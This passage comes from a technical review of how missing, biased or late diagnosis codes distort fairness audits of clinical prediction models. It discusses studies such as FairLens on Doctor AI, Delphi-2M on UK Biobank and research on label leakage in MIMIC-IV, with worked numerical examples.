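Neither condition can be safely assumed. If 5 percent of healthy patients in B had the code, there would be 40 false cases in addition to the 120 real ones. The model would flag only 4 of the 40, and its apparent sensitivity in B would drop from 70 to 55 percent. The code would have a specificity of 95 percent and a PPV of 75 percent, both within the usual range in chart reviews.

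The second condition fails if the patients who get the code are also the ones the model finds easiest to flag. This is likely, because a patient with frequent visits and severe symptoms has more chances to be diagnosed and also gives the model more to work with. Suppose a different model flags 70 percent of coded cases in both groups but only 40 percent of uncoded cases. Its true sensitivity is a weighted average of the two:

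- In A, 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67 percent.
- In B, 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 percent.

An audit against codes would report 70 percent for each group and miss a gap of nine percentage points.

Jeong and colleagues could predict which people with abnormal blood values had a diagnosis on record from information such as age, recent visits and prescriptions, so diagnosis was not random. Among people with diabetes-range values, 20 percent of the tenth with the lowest predicted chance had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 98 percent of the tenth with the highest. The pattern was weaker but still clear for kidney disease and anaemia. Some of the signal for diabetes may come from care that followed the diagnosis, since diagnosed patients have more appointments and prescriptions.

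This affected which model looked best. For anaemia, the team compared a model trained on blood tests with one trained on diagnoses recorded over the next five years. The first model's AUC was 0.08 higher when both were judged against blood tests, but 0.06 lower when they were judged against later diagnoses. Developers usually choose the model that better predicts future codes, which in this case would have been the one that was worse at finding anaemia.

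An audit can also find a gap when coding is equally poor in both groups. Suppose codes capture 60 percent of cases in both groups, but 20 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second have the disease. A model that flags 70 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy patients in each group will have an apparent false positive rate of 15.5 percent in the first group and 22.6 percent in the second. A larger share of the second group's uncoded patients are ill, so more of its correct flags are counted as false positives.

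### When the history is incomplete

To isolate errors in the inputs, suppose that the outcome is measured accurately, for example by giving every patient the same blood test, and that the model's only input is whether the patient already has the code. Everyone with the code has the disease, since the example has no false codes. Among patients without the code, 20 of 820 in A and 80 of 880 in B have the disease, so their chance of disease is 2.4 percent in A and 9.1 percent in B.

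A model without group membership as an input gives all these patients the average risk, 5.9 percent. That is more than double the true risk in A and about a third below the true risk in B. Adding group membership corrects both estimates, because the model can then assign a higher risk to a clean record in B than to one in A. When the label was faulty, the same step made the model less fair. A developer therefore needs to know whether the errors are in the inputs or the label before deciding whether to include race, clinic or insurance. In a model that predicts future codes from past ones, they are usually in both.

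Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give an example with a faulty input and a fairly reliable outcome. They studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Data on the outcome came from cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys. One input was whether participants said that a close relative had had the disease. Black participants said so less often than white participants (5.9 percent versus 8.4 percent) and more often did not know, although they had a higher rate of cancer themselves.

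A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74 percent in white participants but made no difference in Black participants. A model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. When Zink and colleagues added race to the model and let the effect of family history differ by race, calibration improved for both groups. The share of Black participants in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed (the AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.613).

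Under-reporting alone cannot explain much of the difference in predictive value, though Zink and colleagues consider it an important contributor. Suppose 10 percent of Black participants truly had a family history but only 5.9 percent reported it, and that having one raised their odds by 74 percent. Those who reported it would still have the higher risk, and the few unreported cases would barely change the average for everyone else, so the measured increase would fall only from 74 to about 69 percent. Reducing it to zero would require many false reports, a real difference in what family history predicts, or considerable chance variation. The study is convincing evidence that the same entry can mean different things in different groups, but not that missing entries are the main reason.

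### Errors over many visits

A sequential model uses codes from several visits, so a disease that goes uncoded at one visit may be coded at another. If an ill patient has a 50 percent chance of getting the code at each visit, independently of the other visits, 50 percent of ill patients lack the code after one visit, 25 percent after two and about 6 percent after four.

Differences in the number of visits can create a gap between groups even if every clinic codes everyone in the same way. Suppose each visit has an independent 50 percent chance of recording a patient's illness, and patients in one group have made four visits while those in another have made one. Codes will capture 94 percent of the illness in the first group and 50 percent in the second. If the true disease rate is 20 percent in both, the recorded rates will be about 19 and 10 percent, so the group with less care will look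 about half as sick. A developer can reduce the problem by waiting for more visits or by comparing patients with similar numbers of visits.

Neither step helps if the same patients are missed every time. A doctor who attributes a patient's fatigue to stress may do so again next year, and a clinic that never orders a certain test will never find what it would show. The next table gives the share of ill patients who still have no code under three patterns, all of which miss half of them at the first visit:

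| Visits | Each visit independent | 30 percent of patients never coded | Same half always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 30% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 30% | 50% |

The UK Biobank data suggest that real errors are a mixture of chance omissions and omissions that recur in the same patients. After a first abnormal result in primary care, 37 percent of people with kidney values in the disease range and 38 percent of those with anaemia received a diagnosis or relevant treatment within a year. After a second abnormal result at least 90 days later, the figures were 36 and 24 percent. If everyone had the same chance of a diagnosis after each result, the two figures for each disease should be about equal. They are for kidney disease, but the drop for anaemia suggests that doctors repeatedly pass over some patients. People whose haemoglobin was far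 below the threshold were more than twice as likely to be diagnosed within five years as those just below it, so some of these omissions may be reasonable decisions about mild cases.

Persistent errors are also harder to detect, because they affect both a patient's history and later codes. If the 90 and 60 percent in groups A and B are the chances of getting the code at each visit, and the visits are independent, 2.2 percent of the uncoded patients in A and 5.5 percent of those in B will get the code at their next visit. A model can learn from this that a clean record is weaker evidence of health in B. If the coders instead miss the same patients again, no uncoded patient in either group will get the code at the next visit. The model then learns that a clean record means no risk, and an auditor who checks its predictions against the next visit's codes will find no errors.

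Late codes cause a related problem for models that predict new illness. Among UK Biobank members whose first record of diabetes came within a year of enrolling, 48 percent already had a blood test result in the diabetes range at enrolment. If one group waits longer for a diagnosis, the model will treat its members as healthy for longer.

### Fairness constraints on a faulty label

Developers can try to prevent unequal errors with a fairness constraint, a condition the model must satisfy during training or when they set its thresholds. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou et al., 2024) reviews the constraints common in medicine, including equal sensitivity and "equalized odds", which also requires equal false positive rates. If developers check these conditions against diagnosis codes, each constraint can help or harm, depending on the kind of coding error.

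In the running example, requiring equal sensitivity in both groups works well. The model trained on codes flagged patients in A above a true risk of 44 percent but patients in B only above 67 percent, so it flagged a smaller share of the coded cases in B. To equalise the shares, the developer would have to lower the threshold for predicted risk in B from 40 to about 27 percent. Patients in both groups would then be flagged above a true risk of 44 percent.

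A constraint on false positive rates does the opposite. The fair model in the audit table has apparent false positive rates of 11.5 percent in A and 15.5 percent in B. To equalise them by changing only B, a developer would have to remove flags there. Removing 26 percent of them at random would do it, but true sensitivity in B would fall from 70 to 52 percent. Raising the threshold instead would miss fewer real cases, but it would still take care away from a group that the model had been treating equally. A constraint on PPV is even worse. Matching A's apparent PPV of 57 percent would require a true PPV of 95 percent in B, so the model could flag only patients there who were almost certain to be ill.

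Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, proved a general version of this result. They considered labels that miss a fixed share of the positive cases in a disadvantaged group, as in the running example. Decision rules that had equal sensitivity or equal selection rates on the faulty labels also had them on the true labels, but this did not hold for equal false positive rates. With the first two kinds of rule, the faulty labels raised the thresholds in both groups, so fewer people qualified overall. In an experiment with credit scores, they lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Without a fairness constraint, even fairly small errors led the lender to reject all Black applicants, and every constraint they tested prevented this.

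The result depends on the type of error. When Liao and Naghizadeh instead gave false positive labels to the advantaged group, the constraint of equal false positive rates still held, but equal sensitivity generally failed. When they put the error in the inputs, none of the constraints was reliable in general. A constraint that suits a disease with many missing codes may therefore be wrong for one with many false codes.

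Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) show in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* how much harm a fairness constraint can do when labels are wrong in both directions. They randomly flipped 30 percent of the women's labels in census records that researchers use to predict income. Requiring the model to have equal sensitivity for men and women reduced its accuracy for men from 80 to 73 percent, although the men's labels were all correct. The false positive rate rose from 47 to 84 percent for men and from 53 to 78 percent for women. Equalising sensitivity on partly random labels had brought the model close to predicting the same outcome for everyone.

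Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for the true gap in sensitivity that remains when a model satisfies equalized odds on faulty labels. It should not be used to correct an audit of diagnosis codes, because it assumes that among patients without the code, the model flags the ill and the healthy at the same rate. Any useful model flags the ill more often. Applied to the audit table, the formula would give a true sensitivity of 64 percent in A and 48 percent in B, when it is 70 percent in both. The assumption also conflicts with the paper's other assumption that errors are random once the true label and the group are known. The broader conclusion still holds, since equal false positive rates against codes would mean unequal true rates in the running example too.

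*Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, 2021) shows that equalized odds constraints can reduce discrimination in some settings but may increase it if the outcome is measured with error.

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, tried to correct for race directly, using the same synthetic care management data as Mhasawade and colleagues. Their model learned the effect of race on spending, but they entered the same race for every patient when making predictions. The gap in chronic conditions became only slightly smaller. Mhasawade and colleagues had entered each patient's actual race, which probably explains why the gap grew in their study. Fairness in spending did not produce fairness in health in either study.

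Boeschoten and colleagues then treated health as a hidden quantity that affects several imperfect measures, among them spending, chronic conditions and high blood pressure. Predicting this hidden quantity largely closed the gap. The test was somewhat circular, because chronic conditions were used both to compute the new score and to evaluate it. The method also assumes that, among equally healthy people, errors in one measure are unrelated to errors in the others. This assumption often fails in medical records. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have low spending, few diagnoses and no record of high blood pressure, and the model will count these as three separate signs of good health.

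### Why codes cannot reveal their own errors

All of these calculations began with a known disease rate and a known sensitivity. A developer who has only codes knows neither. In group B, 12 percent of patients have the code, and many combinations would produce that figure:

| True disease rate | Sensitivity of the code | Patients with the code |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 12% |
| 15% | 80% | 12% |
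| 20% | 60% | 12% |
| 30% | 40% | 12% |

The same is true for each kind of patient. If 30 percent of people with a certain history have the code, their true risk may be 30 percent with perfect coding or 50 percent with a sensitivity of 60 percent. More records would make the 30 percent estimate more precise but would not separate true risk from sensitivity. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different explanations predict exactly the same data, so no analysis of those data can show which is correct. Codes alone therefore cannot show whether group B is healthier than group A or equally ill but poorly coded.

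An extra assumption can solve the problem, if it is true. The assumption is that all ill patients in a group are equally likely to get the code. If the records also contain some patients who certainly have the disease, and 60 percent of them have the code, then the sensitivity is 60 percent for everyone in the group. Standard methods for learning from incomplete labels assume this constant sensitivity. It did not hold in Jeong and colleagues' data, where the chance of a diagnosis varied widely with the patient's history. They could see this only because UK Biobank had tested everyone's blood.

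An auditor who knew the overall sensitivity in each group still could not settle the audit. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what an auditor can conclude when they know how many cases are hidden but not which people they are. They studied criminal justice, where arrests stand in for crimes as codes stand in for disease. Their main analysis, like the running example, assumes the label has no false positives.

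Their formulas give a lowest and a highest possible value for each measure. The lowest sensitivity occurs if the model flagged none of the hidden cases, and the highest if it flagged all of them. In the audit table, there are 20 hidden cases in A and 80 in B, which leads to these ranges:

| Measure | True value | Possible range in A | Possible range in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 63 to 73% | 42 to 82% |
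| False positive rate | 10% | 9 to 12% | 7 to 17% |
| PPV | 64% | 57 to 66% | 38 to 75% |

The ranges are much wider for B, the group with poorer codes. Even an auditor who knows exactly how many cases are hidden in each group cannot tell whether the model finds a larger share of the cases in A or in B. The extremes of the ranges are unlikely in practice, but Fogliato and colleagues point out that the observed data generally cannot rule them out.

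Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In the recorded data, the score had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. Critics had suggested that such gaps might reflect different rates of reoffending. The researchers asked what would follow if white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but were arrested less. Under most assumptions about who the unarrested offenders were, the gaps grew, so equal true rates would not necessarily remove an apparent gap.

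An auditor needs evidence about disease from a source other than the codes to narrow the ranges. Mhasawade and colleagues' approach requires at least one measure whose errors do not depend on the group, and they do not settle how to find a biased measure without one. A chart review or a blood test can supply the evidence if it includes patients without the code. In group B, all 80 hidden cases are among the 880 patients recorded as healthy, and 56 of them are among the 136 flagged patients whom the auditor would count as false alarms.

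## Audits of models that read sequences of codes

In 2020 Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues presented *FairLens*, a method for auditing any sequential model trained on ICD codes. They were early in pointing out that such models assume a patient's codes are a good proxy for the patient's health, and they cited O'Malley and colleagues on the many ways codes can be wrong. But FairLens treats the recorded codes as correct. It can find groups of patients for whom a model and the records disagree, but it cannot show which is mistaken.

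### How FairLens works

FairLens is meant for a hospital that is considering a commercial model and cannot see inside it. The hospital runs the model on its own past patients and compares the predicted codes for each visit with the codes on file. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor splits the patients into groups by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance, or any combination of these.
2. The software gives each group a disparity score, which measures how far the predicted codes differ from the recorded ones.
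3. It ranks the groups by their scores, so that experts can look at the worst ones first.
4. For a chosen group, it compares how often each code appears in the predictions and in the records. It lists the three codes that the model predicts too often by the widest margin, and the three that it predicts too rarely.
5. The auditor picks one of these codes, and a program called DoctorXAI looks for the entries in patients' histories that led to the error. It produces a rule for each patient, such as the presence or absence of an earlier code, and FairLens reports the codes that appear in the rules most often.

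The score in the second step can be any measure of error. For models that predict many codes at once, Panigutti and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which here compares each code's share of all the codes predicted for a group with its share of the codes recorded for that group. The distance is the least work needed to make the predicted shares match the recorded ones. Work is the amount of share moved from one code to another multiplied by how far apart the two codes are, added up over all the moves.

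Suppose the predictions for a group are 70 percent hypertension, 20 percent diabetes and 10 percent asthma, while the records contain 50, 30 and 20 percent. To match the records, 20 percentage points must move from hypertension, 10 to diabetes and 10 to asthma. If every code is one unit from every other, the score is 0.2. If diabetes is one unit from hypertension but asthma is three, the score is 0.4. The score therefore depends on the distances the auditor assigns between diseases, and the 2020 paper does not give the ones it used.

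The measure also compares totals for a group, so it ignores which patient has which disease. If a model predicts diabetes for one patient and asthma for another, and the records show the reverse, both predictions are wrong but the distance is zero. A group can therefore get a good score even if the model is useless for its members. The 2021 journal version of *FairLens* reports that a disparity metric designed for models that predict many codes worked when tested against other standard metrics.

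### The trial on Doctor AI

Panigutti and colleagues tested the method on Doctor AI, a recurrent model that Choi and colleagues built from Californian primary care records. They imagined that Doctor AI was a commercial product, that its published accuracy was the manufacturer's claim, and that the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV was considering using it. Of the 383,220 patients in the database, they kept the 43,697 who had at least two admissions with ICD-9 codes. They trained and tuned the model on 34,035 of these patients and audited it on the other 9,662.

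An auditor would first check the model's overall accuracy:

| Guesses allowed | Recall in the original paper | Recall on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.3% | 48.1% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 62.3% |
| 30 | 79.6% | 71.2% |

Panigutti and colleagues trained Doctor AI afresh on patients from the hospital where they tested it, so the drop does not show how well a model from one hospital works at another. They also gave it a harder task. Patients in MIMIC-IV had fewer than four admissions each, with about eleven codes per admission, while those in Choi and colleagues' data had about 55 visits each, with about three codes per visit. The model had a shorter history to learn from, and its ten guesses could not cover eleven codes unless some of the codes fell into the same category. The two teams also grouped the codes into different sets of categories.

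The audit then compared 432 groups. The number comes from two sexes, five ethnic categories, five age bands and three types of insurance, each with the extra option of leaving that attribute open (3 × 6 × 6 × 4). Doctor AI did very well on infants and tended to do worse on patients over 65. It also seemed to make more errors for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, than for those on Medicare. These four groups had the highest disparity scores:

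| Group | Size | Predicted too often | Predicted too rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men aged 15–25 on Medicaid | 16 | Mood disorders (+0.278), hypertension (+0.145), anxiety (+0.092) | Schizophrenia (−0.082), substance-related disorders (−0.075), administrative admission (−0.065) |
| Asian men aged 45–65 on Medicaid | 34 | Hypertension (+0.095), fluid disorders (+0.047), past mental illness (+0.046) | Dizziness (−0.022), acute kidney failure (−0.021), head and neck cancer (−0.017) |
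| Asian patients aged 45–65 on Medicaid | 52 | Hypertension (+0.095), miscellaneous codes (+0.043), past mental illness (+0.040) | Dizziness (−0.021), genitourinary symptoms (−0.019), chest pain (−0.015) |
| Hispanic patients aged 15–25 | 85 | Pregnancy-related codes (+0.067), hypertension (+0.062), miscellaneous codes (+0.054) | Tonsillitis (−0.024), biliary disease (−0.019), developmental disorders (−0.018) |

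The figures in brackets are each code's relative frequency in the predictions minus its relative frequency in the records. FairLens calls these differences over-diagnosis and under-diagnosis, but they only measure disagreement with the records.

### What the result for young Black men shows

At first sight, Doctor AI seems to mistake schizophrenia for mood disorders in young Black men. There are at least three other explanations.

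One possible explanation is that the records are wrong. Gara and colleagues found that clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in white patients after adjusting for experts' assessments. If clinicians in Boston did the same, some of the men with a schizophrenia code really had a mood disorder, and the model's predictions for them were correct. Adjusting the model to match the codes would then make it repeat the clinicians' mistake. Hospital staff may also have left mood disorders uncoded, since codes are often missing in MIMIC. Nobody reassessed these men, so the trial cannot show whether either happened.

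The second explanation is chance. Suppose a model correctly gives every patient in a group a 20 percent risk of a mood disorder. The share of patients who turn out to have one will differ from 20 percent by an average of 8 percentage points in groups of 16 and 0.8 points in groups of 1,600. Because a distance can't be negative, these random differences can't cancel out, and small groups will tend to score badly even if the model is equally good for everyone. One or two men with several admissions each could account for the whole shortfall in schizophrenia.

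Panigutti and colleagues noticed that the scores varied most among the smaller groups. They took this as a sign of possible fairness problems for rare kinds of patients, but chance would produce the same pattern. The groups also overlap. All 34 Asian men in second place are among the 52 Asian patients in third place, so the two findings are not independent.

To estimate how much of a gap between groups is due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the group labels among patients many times and measure the gaps each time. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for two published models, one that predicts bleeding in people who take a common type of antidepressant and one that predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The gaps were larger between groups defined by both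 race and gender than between groups defined by either one alone, but most were about the size expected if group membership were random.

The risk is greater when software searches for the worst groups. In *Auditing Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning for Health with Severity-based LOGAN*, Ovalle, Dev and colleagues (2022) looked for clusters of similar patients within which a model's accuracy differed most between two groups. They tried to keep severity of illness similar so that a gap would not arise just because one group was sicker. The model predicted deaths in intensive care, an outcome that does not depend on diagnosis codes. Overall, it was 9.1 percentage points less accurate for patients with diabetes than for those without, but in the worst cluster the gap was 37.1 points. The test set had only 309 patients, and the accuracies in that cluster, 54.5 and 91.7 percent, would result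 from correct predictions for 6 of 11 patients in one group and 11 of 12 in the other.

The third explanation for the FairLens result is that Doctor AI predicts common diseases too often for everyone. Hypertension is on the list for all four groups, including the two aged 15 to 25, who rarely have it. A model with little information about a patient will tend to predict common diagnoses, and mood disorders are more common than schizophrenia. If the model made the same error for young white men on Medicaid, race would be an unlikely cause, but the paper shows the code lists for only four of the 432 groups, and none of those four is white.

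In the final step of the audit, the three earlier entries that most often explained the excess of mood disorders were suicidal thoughts, a live birth, and the absence of syringomyelia, a rare disease of the spinal cord. The code for a live birth (V27.0) belongs on a mother's record, so it should not appear in the histories of 16 men. At this point the paper describes the patients as young, Black and on Medicaid, but does not mention their sex. The explanation therefore probably covers women too, and may reveal little about the men at the top of the ranking. The absence of syringomyelia is uninformative because almost nobody has the disease. Only suicidal thoughts have an obvious clinical link to mood disorders.

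The trial therefore does not establish that Doctor AI is biased against young Black men. FairLens is still useful for deciding which charts to read, because it needs no access to the model's internal workings and narrows hundreds of groups and diseases to a short list of disagreements. Reviewers could read the notes of patients for whom the model predicted a mood disorder that was not on file, and of a random sample of the other patients, without seeing race, codes or predictions. For 16 patients this would be little work. Before choosing charts, an auditor should remove groups whose scores could easily be due to chance, or combine them into larger ones.

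### How missing records affected Delphi-2M

Shmatko and colleagues found a different problem in Delphi-2M, the transformer they trained on the histories of about 400,000 people in UK Biobank. Besides learning which diseases tend to follow one another, the model had learned which sources of data were available for each person.

UK Biobank assembles each history from questionnaires, general practice records, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries. Records of common diseases tend to come from questionnaires and general practices, while those of acute ones such as heart attacks come mostly from hospitals. Some sources are missing for some people or periods, which removes many diagnoses at once. For diseases found only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicted rates about ten times as high, on average, for people who already had other hospital diagnoses on file as for people who had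 none. For septicaemia, where 93 percent of diagnoses came from hospitals, the predicted rate was eight times as high.

A hypothetical example shows how missing sources can have this effect. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 2 percent risk of septicaemia. Hospitals treat every case, but the database collects hospital records for only 5,000 of the people. Of these 5,000, 3,000 have already been in hospital for something else.

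| | Earlier hospital diagnosis on file | None on file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| True cases of septicaemia | 60 | 140 |
| Recorded cases | 60 | 40 |
| Recorded rate | 2.0% | 0.6% |

Of the 7,000 people with no hospital diagnosis on file, 5,000 are missing all their hospital records, so their septicaemia doesn't appear in the data. A model trained on these records would learn that people with any earlier hospital diagnosis are 3.5 times as likely to get septicaemia, even though everyone's risk is the same.

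In reality, people who have been in hospital are often sicker, so part of the effect is likely to be real. If their true risk were 2.3 times as high as that of other people, the missing records in this example would make it appear eight times as high. Shmatko and colleagues say that some of these associations may reflect how patients are really diagnosed, or diseases that cluster in one care setting, but that others appear to be artefacts of incomplete data. They do not estimate how much of the tenfold difference is real.

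If one group's hospital records were less complete than another's, Delphi-2M would unfairly underestimate that group's risk of serious acute disease. An audit within UK Biobank could easily miss this, because when a person's hospital records are missing both before and after the prediction date, the model predicts few diseases diagnosed in hospital and the auditor finds few in the records. Delphi-2M's predicted rates closely matched the recorded rates in UK Biobank, but they would do so whether or not the records were complete.

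### Testing Delphi-2M in Denmark and across groups

A test on data from another country is more informative because the records have different gaps. Shmatko and colleagues applied Delphi-2M without retraining to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. They gave it each person's history up to the start of 2016, skipped a year, and compared its predictions with the new diagnoses in 2017. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. The model also tended to do well on the same diseases in both countries (a correlation of 0.76).

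The Danish histories come from a national register of hospital admissions, so a hospital code there mostly shows that the person was in hospital and gives little information about whether records are available. If Delphi-2M had relied mainly on gaps in the British data, its accuracy should have fallen further on the Danish data. But AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, so the result does not show that the predicted rates were right for Denmark. People who have been in hospital probably have a higher risk of returning, so a model that exaggerated the difference could still rank them correctly. The Danish data used to check the predictions were also codes, and the published comparison averages over the whole population.

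Shmatko and colleagues also compared subgroups in UK Biobank, where recorded disease rates were lower among white participants than among others, and higher among people living in more deprived areas. Delphi-2M's predictions reproduced both patterns, although neither ethnicity nor deprivation was an input. If poorer participants have more undiagnosed illness, both the records and the predictions understate the true difference between richer and poorer participants. UK Biobank's volunteers are also richer, better educated and more often white than the British population, so the poorest patients may be least well represented.

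For each disease, the team then tested whether accuracy differed between subgroups by more than chance would explain. They calculated the AUC in every subgroup and how many standard errors it was from the average across subgroups. They left out age and sex brackets with fewer than six cases and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. A supplementary table lists the diseases for which Delphi-2M may favour certain groups.

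This protects against chance findings much better than ranking by raw scores, but it makes moderate gaps hard to detect. With 1,000 diseases and five groups, for example, there are 5,000 comparisons, and a group's AUC would have to be about 4.4 standard errors from the average to count as different. If the standard error were 0.03, a group's AUC of 0.65 would not count as different from an average of 0.76.

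Even a very large study of this kind could miss under-coding. If codes miss cases at random within a group, the model underestimates the group's risk but still ranks its members correctly, so the AUC does not change.

### What newer models learn from the records

For *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), Antal, Csutora and colleagues looked for traces of record-keeping inside a model instead of in its predictions. They trained a small transformer, inspired by Delphi-2M, on 5.1 million first diagnoses in UK Biobank. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal numbers into simpler components, and found 7,712 components. Only a few are active at a time, so researchers can examine what each one responds to.

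One component responded almost entirely to illnesses that participants had reported themselves, and mainly to those dated 1 July, which the database probably fills in when the exact date is unknown. The component switched off every time the researchers moved one of these diagnoses to 15 June, and it switched on in 90.6 percent of cases when they moved other diagnoses to 1 July. The model had no data on where each diagnosis came from, but it could identify many self-reports by their date.

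Another component responded to asthma, especially in April and May, which could reflect a real seasonal pattern such as a reaction to pollen. Both components follow the calendar, and recognizing that the first has nothing to do with disease requires knowing how UK Biobank assigns dates.

Antal and colleagues tested whether such components affect a prediction by training a classifier to identify treatment-resistant depression, which they inferred from patients' prescriptions. They displayed ten of the classifier's most influential components, including anxiety, back pain and obesity, as well as one linked to diagnoses recorded in primary care and one linked to dates between 1997 and 2005. The classifier was only moderately accurate (an AUC of 0.643), and the team did not compare demographic groups. The study therefore shows that a model can use recording habits in a clinical prediction, but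 not that this disadvantages anyone. Delphi-2M may also have learned less from dates, because it receives a person's age at each diagnosis and not the calendar date.

Habits of care also affect how predictable a patient's next code is. In *DT-Transformer*, Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Delphi-2M on the records of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system with 11 hospitals. The model predicted the next new diagnosis, typically 42 days ahead, with a median AUC of 0.871. When it used records up to the end of 2022 to predict new diagnoses in 2024, the median AUC was 0.713. Predictions based on age and sex alone were better than the model's for deaths and pregnancy-related conditions.

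Some decline is natural, because the distant future is harder to predict. But codes recorded a few weeks apart often belong to the same investigation. A patient may get a code for chest pain, then one for an abnormal heart scan, then one for coronary disease. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that next-diagnosis predictions often reflect an acute illness or the gradual refinement of a diagnosis. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, warned that a model may learn what a clinician is likely to do next without adding any insight into the patient. They studied this by training models only on administrative data generated by clinicians' actions in 42.9 million admissions.

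Differences in how doctors investigate symptoms can distort a comparison between groups. If doctors investigate one group's symptoms promptly, its members' codes will follow predictable sequences and the model will look accurate. If doctors dismiss the same symptoms in another group, the next code may come from an emergency admission that could not have been predicted from the record. The auditor will find lower accuracy in the second group, but the main cause may be the care its members received, and a better model might not be able to correct the difference.

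Zhu and colleagues also tested a version of the model that kept repeated diagnoses. It was slightly worse at predicting new diseases in the held-out patients, with an AUC 0.014 to 0.020 lower for predictions up to a year ahead. Most repeats seemed to be further paperwork for the same episode of care. The records also lacked care that patients received outside the network. The team advises checking such models for fairness before use, but did not audit its own by race or income.

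Some subgroup tests in this field compare patients by illness rather than by demographic group. *DT-BEHRT* compares patients with different accompanying illnesses, such as diabetes, heart failure and cancer. If codes define these subgroups, as they usually do, a patient with uncoded diabetes does not count as diabetic in the test. The paper also reports the model's average score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, for predicting diseases at the next visit. In MIMIC-IV, this score was 47.2 for patients with at least three visits and 44.6 for all patients. People who see doctors less often may therefore get worse predictions, though the two sets of patients also differ in how common each disease is.

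*Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction* (2026), a critique of a related model called GT-BEHRT, recommends that researchers routinely report results by number of visits, check calibration in each demographic group, give confidence intervals for fairness measures, and describe the patients they excluded. The last recommendation matters for the FairLens trial, which kept only about 11 percent of the patients in MIMIC-IV. Most of the excluded patients had too few admissions with ICD-9 codes, and they could include people who had trouble getting care.

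### Codes written after the outcome

An audit can also go wrong because a model was given codes that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. Hospital coders finalise the codes after discharge. If a model uses them to predict something that happened during the same stay, such as the patient's death, the codes partly reveal the outcome, which researchers call label leakage.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how strong the effect can be. They used 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, of which 2.0 percent ended in death, and trained three simple models to predict death from the codes for the same admission. The models received no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs, yet their AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record from the same dataset.

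This is because of the codes that contributed most. In one of the models, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. The other two models relied heavily on codes for do-not-resuscitate orders and palliative care. Most of these codes would not have been recorded yet at admission, when a prediction might help. A less obvious predictor was a code for a scratched cornea, the 17th most important in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may be a sign that the patient will survive.

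The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC, chosen by citation count. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used ICD codes from that admission as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against it. The reviewers suspect the mistake is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but have no evidence for this.

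A sequential model avoids this form of leakage if it uses only codes from earlier visits. The risk returns if researchers adapt the model to predict death or length of stay and include the current visit in the patient's history. *DT-BEHRT* reports an AUC of 0.962 for predicting deaths in hospital in MIMIC-IV. A figure this high is a reason to check whether the inputs include codes from the patient's final stay, though it does not prove leakage.

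The safest remedy is to give the model only what the hospital's computer had stored by the time of the prediction. For diagnoses, this might mean codes from earlier admissions or a list of the patient's problems with the date of each entry. Even old codes need care, because hospitals may revise them during disputes with insurers. American hospitals mark which conditions were present on admission, but coders add this mark after assigning the codes, so it does not show what clinicians knew on the first day.

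Two studies take such precautions. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) excludes MIMIC-IV diagnosis codes from an intensive care model that makes its prediction after 48 hours, because the codes have no time stamps. The researchers also found that an earlier version of their model had used the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until discharge, and they replaced all their previous results. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) gives results for both the first 48 hours and the whole stay. The whole-stay results are inflated because orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment can reveal that a patient is about to die.

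Leakage can make an audit show a gap between groups when there would be none in practice. Suppose that 50 percent of the patients who die in group A have a palliative care code, compared with 20 percent of those who die in group B. A model flags everyone with the code and 40 percent of the other patients who die. Its sensitivity is 70 percent in A and 52 percent in B, so an auditor would report a gap of 18 percentage points. If the model did not use the code and flagged 40 percent of all the patients who die in each group, the gap would disappear. With other numbers, leakage could hide a real gap.

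Late codes also cause problems when they are the outcome a model predicts. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that a diagnosis code usually does not show when clinicians made the diagnosis. A model may therefore appear to predict a disease that doctors had already diagnosed.

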